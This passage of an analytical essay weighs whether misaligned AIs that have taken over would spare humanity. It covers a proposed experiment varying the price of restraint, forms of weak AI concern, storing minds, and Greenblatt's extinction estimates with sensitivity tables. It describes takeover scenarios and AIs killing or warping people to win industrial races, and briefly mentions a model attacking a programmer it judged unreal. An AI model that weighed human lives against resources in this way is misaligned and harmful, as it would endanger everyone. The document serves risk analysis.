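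### An experiment that would vary the price

The most direct test of the dispute would give a model two methods that both work, one of which harms people, and vary how much of its score it loses by using the safe one. Across runs, the loss could be zero, a millionth, a thousandth, a hundredth, a tenth or half of the score. The loss at which the model switched from mostly sparing people to mostly harming them would provide an estimate of how much it would give up to spare them. A model that harmed people just as often at every level of loss, including zero, would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the size of the loss is irrelevant. A model that spared people only when the loss was a hundredth or less would support the view that humans are in danger mainly when sparing them means giving up a lot.

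Experiments would need to test each size of penalty for using the safe method, both with and without a rival. In one version the rival would use the harmful method, and in another a binding rule would hold the model and its rival to the safe method. If the model harmed people when its rival could get ahead but spared them under the rule, this would support the argument that agreements between AIs could protect humans.

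Researchers would also need to compare equal losses with and without a rival. A model might give up a tenth of its score to protect people when it is alone, but refuse if a competitor would gain that tenth. It would then drop protections for people sooner in a race than the size of the loss alone would predict.

None of these tests varies a model's loss from restraint in small steps, both with and without a rival. Mohammadi and Yavari come closest, since they compare restraint that loses the model nothing with restraint that can be fatal to it. But they test nothing in between, and four identical agents share the battery in every game, so a restrained model never plays alone or against a ruthless one.

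Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would have limits. The score might not affect the model's choices, so losing half of it would be no sacrifice. The model might also treat a loss of a millionth as zero, or recognise the test. The experiment could still show whether restraint in current models fades gradually as the sacrifice grows, collapses at some point, or hardly changes.

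## Whether a weak concern for humans would pay the higher price, and what forecasters estimate

A temporary increase in what an AI must give up to spare humans matters most if the AI cares about them only a little. Its choice depends on both how much it cares and what form its concern takes.

### Four forms of concern

Suppose an AI is willing to give up a fixed share, such as a millionth, of everything it will ever own to spare humanity. If it has no rivals, it would accept a month's pause, which loses it about one part in 60 billion. It would not accept that pause in a race between two equal AIs whose industries double monthly, because pausing alone would shift a sixth of the total to its rival. It would also not spare people if killing them added even one percentage point to its chance of keeping power.

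Even without rivals, an AI that spent only a millionth of its current resources on humans could not feed everyone at first. Feeding people in shelters takes about 12,500 watts each. A millionth of the world's present energy supply would feed about 1,500 people, and a millionth of what industry could use at the 1% heat level would feed about 100,000. Feeding all eight billion would require the AI's industry to use 10²⁰ watts, which is more than 22 doublings from now. To save everyone, the AI would have to borrow against its future by spending more than its usual share early on. It would do this if it planned over its whole future, but not if it divided each year's output among its goals.

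Other AIs might value human survival at a fixed amount, however much they own. A reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use for its own ends. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so the reader expected it to slow its expansion a little rather than kill them. But by Ord's figures, at least 5,000 stars move out of reach every second, so this AI would wait less than half an hour. It would have to value human survival at a quarter of a galaxy to wait a month, and at over three billion galaxies to pause alone in the race with monthly doubling.

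An AI might also follow a rule against harming beings that already exist, and never weigh that rule against resources. One participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs trained on human culture to respect the boundaries of other creatures. Such an AI would have no urge to create humans if none existed, but it would leave them alone because they already exist. It would treat a society of octopus people the same way.

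A temporary peak in the cost makes no difference to an AI that never weighs the cost, so this form of concern could protect people when the others fail. How well it protects them depends largely on what the rule forbids. A rule against killing might still permit an industry whose waste heat kills people as a side effect. A rule that also forbade such side effects would slow the AI in a race, and it might lose to rivals without that rule. An AI could also misjudge whether the rule applied, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that the programmer it was attacking was not a real person.

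Finally, an AI might care about humans but be too impatient to wait for them. If it values results a year from now 1% less than the same results today, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200 of what it values, which is some 50 million times the share of galaxies lost to the same delay. If it would give up only a billionth of what it values to spare humans, it would wait about three seconds. Even at a discount rate of about a thousandth of a percent a year, a month's delay would lose it one part in a million, the level at which Greenblatt starts to count an AI as impatient.

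### Whether slight caring buys a slight share

The argument that a billionth of an AI's resources is little to give up works best for an AI that sets aside a share of its resources for humans. A reader objected to Greenblatt that an AI that cares slightly about humans need not do this. If preserving Earth means losing one galaxy, the AI loses around a hundred billion stars, even if there are billions of other galaxies. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches instead of spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

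The disagreement turns on how an AI's satisfaction grows with what it owns. If each further galaxy is worth as much to it as the last, it spares humans only if it values them more than the galaxies it would lose, and growing richer never makes it more generous. Suppose instead that its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources and that human survival adds a fixed amount v. It would then give up any share s for which:

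ln(1 − s) + v > 0, so s < 1 − e^(−v)

For small v, this is almost exactly v, whether the AI owns one star or a billion galaxies. The objection is that Greenblatt's argument depends on something like this second kind of AI, and that he had no reason to expect it.

Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. By a small motivation, he meant that the AI would actually give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources when it had to decide. An AI that mildly prefers a universe with humans in it, but would not forgo a galaxy for them, does not qualify. He thought this definition was natural because even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader answered that this describes people better than AIs trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for results.

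The reply answers the charge of a fallacy, but only by defining the motive to include a willingness to make the sacrifice. The objection then becomes a reason to doubt that many AIs would have such a motive. The lower end of Greenblatt's range is also too small for the delay he estimates, because a trillionth covers less than two days and he allows for up to a month.

### Whether the AI would keep people as they are

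Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a weak concern would do people much good even if an AI acted on it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement to their book, they suppose that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences. One of these is for free people to get what they want, and the AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on it. They expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, and they think an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit humans too.

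The AI could also interpret the wish in many ways. It might grant every request within an energy budget until somebody asked for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, and conclude that an AI has to care about people in precisely the right way, which developers who hurry are unlikely to achieve.

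Christiano had already disputed this view in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He argued that people who try to help a weaker species and find that it hates their help will normally try something else. They can avoid doing something the species considers as bad as death without a theory of what it would ideally want. Soares replied that people might agree to each of a series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

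Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different doubt in the same discussion. He thinks that an AI might begin with ordinary kindness and lose it by thinking harder about what kindness means. It might decide to favour some idealised human-like mind over the people who are alive. Another participant answered that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself in ways it could foresee would be horrifying. Habryka replied that the change could horrify us without horrifying the AI.

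This argument affects how many AIs have the right kind of concern, but it doesn't make people any easier to spare. An AI that wants edited humans still has to preserve living people, or records of them, through the takeover and the industrial expansion. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent, so by his definition a distorted concern may not save anyone.

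A weak preference about humans could also be cruel. A commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want, but he was arguing only against the idea that it would be indifferent to them.

### Storing people and restoring them later

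A patient AI can postpone most of its minor goals until it has won, but it can postpone keeping people alive only if it finds a way to store them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post arguing that humans will probably survive with very little power, suggests two ways in its comments. The AI could record everyone's mind digitally and later run the recordings or rebuild the bodies, once Earth was no longer so useful to its industry. Or it could keep only genetic data and the contents of the internet and use them to start humanity again, although this would kill everyone now alive. A third possibility would be to freeze people's bodies while the planet overheats.

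Storage would help most during the takeover. People in storage cannot fight back or build a second superintelligence, so storing them would give the AI nearly as much security as killing them. Storage would help less in a race. Even if an AI could scan eight billion brains in two days, a two-day pause would put its rival 5% ahead if industries doubled monthly and 22% ahead if they doubled weekly. Collecting genetic data would take far less time, because an AI needs samples from only a small part of the population, but it would not save any living person.

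The stored people would also depend on the AI continuing to care about them. An AI willing to give up a fixed share of its resources could easily restore everyone later, when a whole star would be a negligible part of what it owned. An impatient AI would care little about restoring them in the distant future, and might always have something more urgent to do.

Whether restored people would have survived depends partly on what makes someone the same person. One participant in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cared about continuing to experience life in the first person, and thought a copy with similar memories would be more like a twin. The opposing view was that a person is lost only when too little of the brain remains for anyone to work out what their mind was like.

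Greenblatt judges uploads by whether the person consented, and he counts copies that the AI never runs as deaths. By his definition, creating new humans with no real connection to anyone now living would not prevent extinction. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell recorded minds to aliens, and he thinks most people would call this death. If they are right, an AI could satisfy a weak concern for humans by storing their minds, without sparing anyone in the ordinary sense.

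### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate in Redwood Research's notes combines how much misaligned AIs would give up to spare humanity with how much they would have to give up. It assumes that they have already taken over. He gives two main reasons why they might have a small motive to keep people alive: they might care a little themselves, or others who care might compensate them. Those others could be aliens they meet later, or distant civilisations they never meet but whose decisions they can predict and try to influence through their own. In replies to readers, he called both reasons more likely than not and gave more weight to compensation. However, the compensation would come long after the AIs had taken over, and nobody is likely to offer a sixth of the universe for human lives.

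The estimate then goes as follows:

- The AIs have at least a small motive with a probability of about 85%.
- There is about a 20% chance that a small motive does not suffice. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or around 70%, in which the motive exists and is enough.
- There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth over a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would often be enough where a small motive was not, so Greenblatt lowers the 20% to 15%.
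- Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all. After allowing for this, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.
- The AIs might actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death. This adds perhaps an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.
- If industry does not wipe humans out, the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

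The three chances of extinction combine to 22% if the risks are independent. Greenblatt gives the total as roughly 25% and estimates expected deaths at about 50% of everyone alive.

Competition and impatience figure mainly in the 20%, which covers AIs that are too impatient to wait, AIs in an industrial race without an agreement, and AIs that fail to act on such a small priority. Greenblatt does not say how much each contributes. In another discussion, he was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans, but he accepted that in an all-out race, an AI that would spend only a millionth or a billionth of its resources on humans might be unable to save them.

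### If small motives fail more often

Someone who expects races to be common, or agreements between AIs to be rare, would raise the 20%. The table shows what happens at 40% and 60%. Its main columns assume that:

- the AIs still have at least a small motive in 85% of cases;
- the chance of a stronger motive still lowers the risk of failure by a quarter, from 40% to 30% and from 60% to 45%;
- the allowance for AIs that do not want to expand quickly stays in proportion;
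- everyone dies in three-fifths of the cases where industry kills a high fraction of people, as in Greenblatt's figures;
- the other causes of death are independent and as likely as before, with the active wish to kill accounting for 6% of people on average.

The last column drops the second assumption. In a race between two equal AIs, one that paused alone for a month would lose 1.4% of the total if industries doubled yearly and about 17% if they doubled monthly. Both losses are larger than a thousandth of the total, so a concern for humans worth only that much would be too weak to make an AI pause.

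| Chance that a small motive does not suffice | Industry kills a high fraction | Extinction from all causes | Expected deaths | Extinction if a stronger motive does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 22% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 36% | 29% | 56% | 33% |
| 60% | 48% | 35% | 63% | 41% |

Tripling the chance of failure therefore raises the risk of extinction by about half in the main calculation. The increase could be smaller. Greenblatt does not explain why industry kills everyone in 15% of cases, but 15% is also the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone. If only those AIs wiped out humanity, and AIs whose concern fell short still saved some people in shelters, the risk of extinction would stay at 22% in every row. Expected deaths would still rise, to about 60% in the last row.

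It could also be larger, because a race would affect more than industry. AIs in conflict would have more reason to kill people during a takeover and to threaten humans whom a rival wanted to protect. The table holds both risks constant.

The estimate is more sensitive to whether AIs would care about humans at all than to whether a weak concern could survive a race. Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care even a little at 85%, but the reader who imagined the AI with a price for each star could not honestly go above 10% to 15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5%, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives an 80% chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, whereas tripling the risk of failure gives only 48%.

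### What other people estimate

Published figures differ widely, partly because they answer different questions:

| Source | Estimate | Given what |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes | 25% extinction, 50% of people dead on average | AI takeover |
| Christiano, under *But why would the AI kill us?* | About 50% for billions of deaths | AI takeover |
| The critic who compared takeovers to airliner accidents | 29% extinction or a few people kept as in a zoo, 8% between 1% and 99% dead, 63% under 1% dead | Not conditional on takeover |

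The critic's figures are worse than Greenblatt's when both assume a takeover, although they look milder at first. The critic says they imply 89% expected deaths given a takeover, which follows if the 63% includes no takeovers and the middle group loses about half of humanity. The probability of a takeover is then 37%, and extinction or something close to it follows in 29 of those 37 cases, or 78%, which is three times Greenblatt's figure. The gap comes more from the critic's view that people would resist until one side lost completely than from any disagreement about galaxies.

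Christiano has also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, which again implies a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most humans. Shlegeris, who mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover, put the chance of one within ten years at about 35%. Multiplying this by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover yields a chance of extinction of roughly 9%.

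Few polls cover what happens after a takeover. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked how likely mass loss of life would be given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The 12 respondents gave a median of 15%. That figure includes futures in which nobody loses control of AI, so it is not comparable with Greenblatt's 50%. The organiser, who also answered 15%, thought that sparing Earth from overheating would take only about a month, but worried about AIs that discount the future or fight one another.

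Larger surveys combine death and loss of power in one estimate. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Someone could answer 25% whether they expected a takeover to kill everyone or nobody. The summit also selected for people who were already worried. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the odds of 10%, 20% or more that caused public alarm in September 2026 were for an AI catastrophe in general.

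These estimates are too imprecise to settle whether the risk of extinction after a takeover is 22% or 35%. Christiano asks readers to treat his estimates as having half a significant figure, and says he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. Under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then about a third, and later perhaps 20%. His 2025 figure for literal extinction, a stricter outcome, is 25%. These changes in his estimates are as large as the effect of doubling or tripling the risk that a small motive fails.

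Agreement between forecasters also adds little evidence. Greenblatt, Christiano and Shlegeris have discussed these arguments with one another for years, and there are no past takeovers to check anyone's record against. People outside that circle disagree far more. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and people with good forecasting records on other questions for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, not counting the seven people who answered zero.

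A more useful poll would ask each person how likely humans are to survive a takeover by a single AI, and how likely they are to survive one in which several AIs race without an agreement. The difference between the two answers would show how much that person thinks competition matters, even if neither estimate were very reliable on its own.
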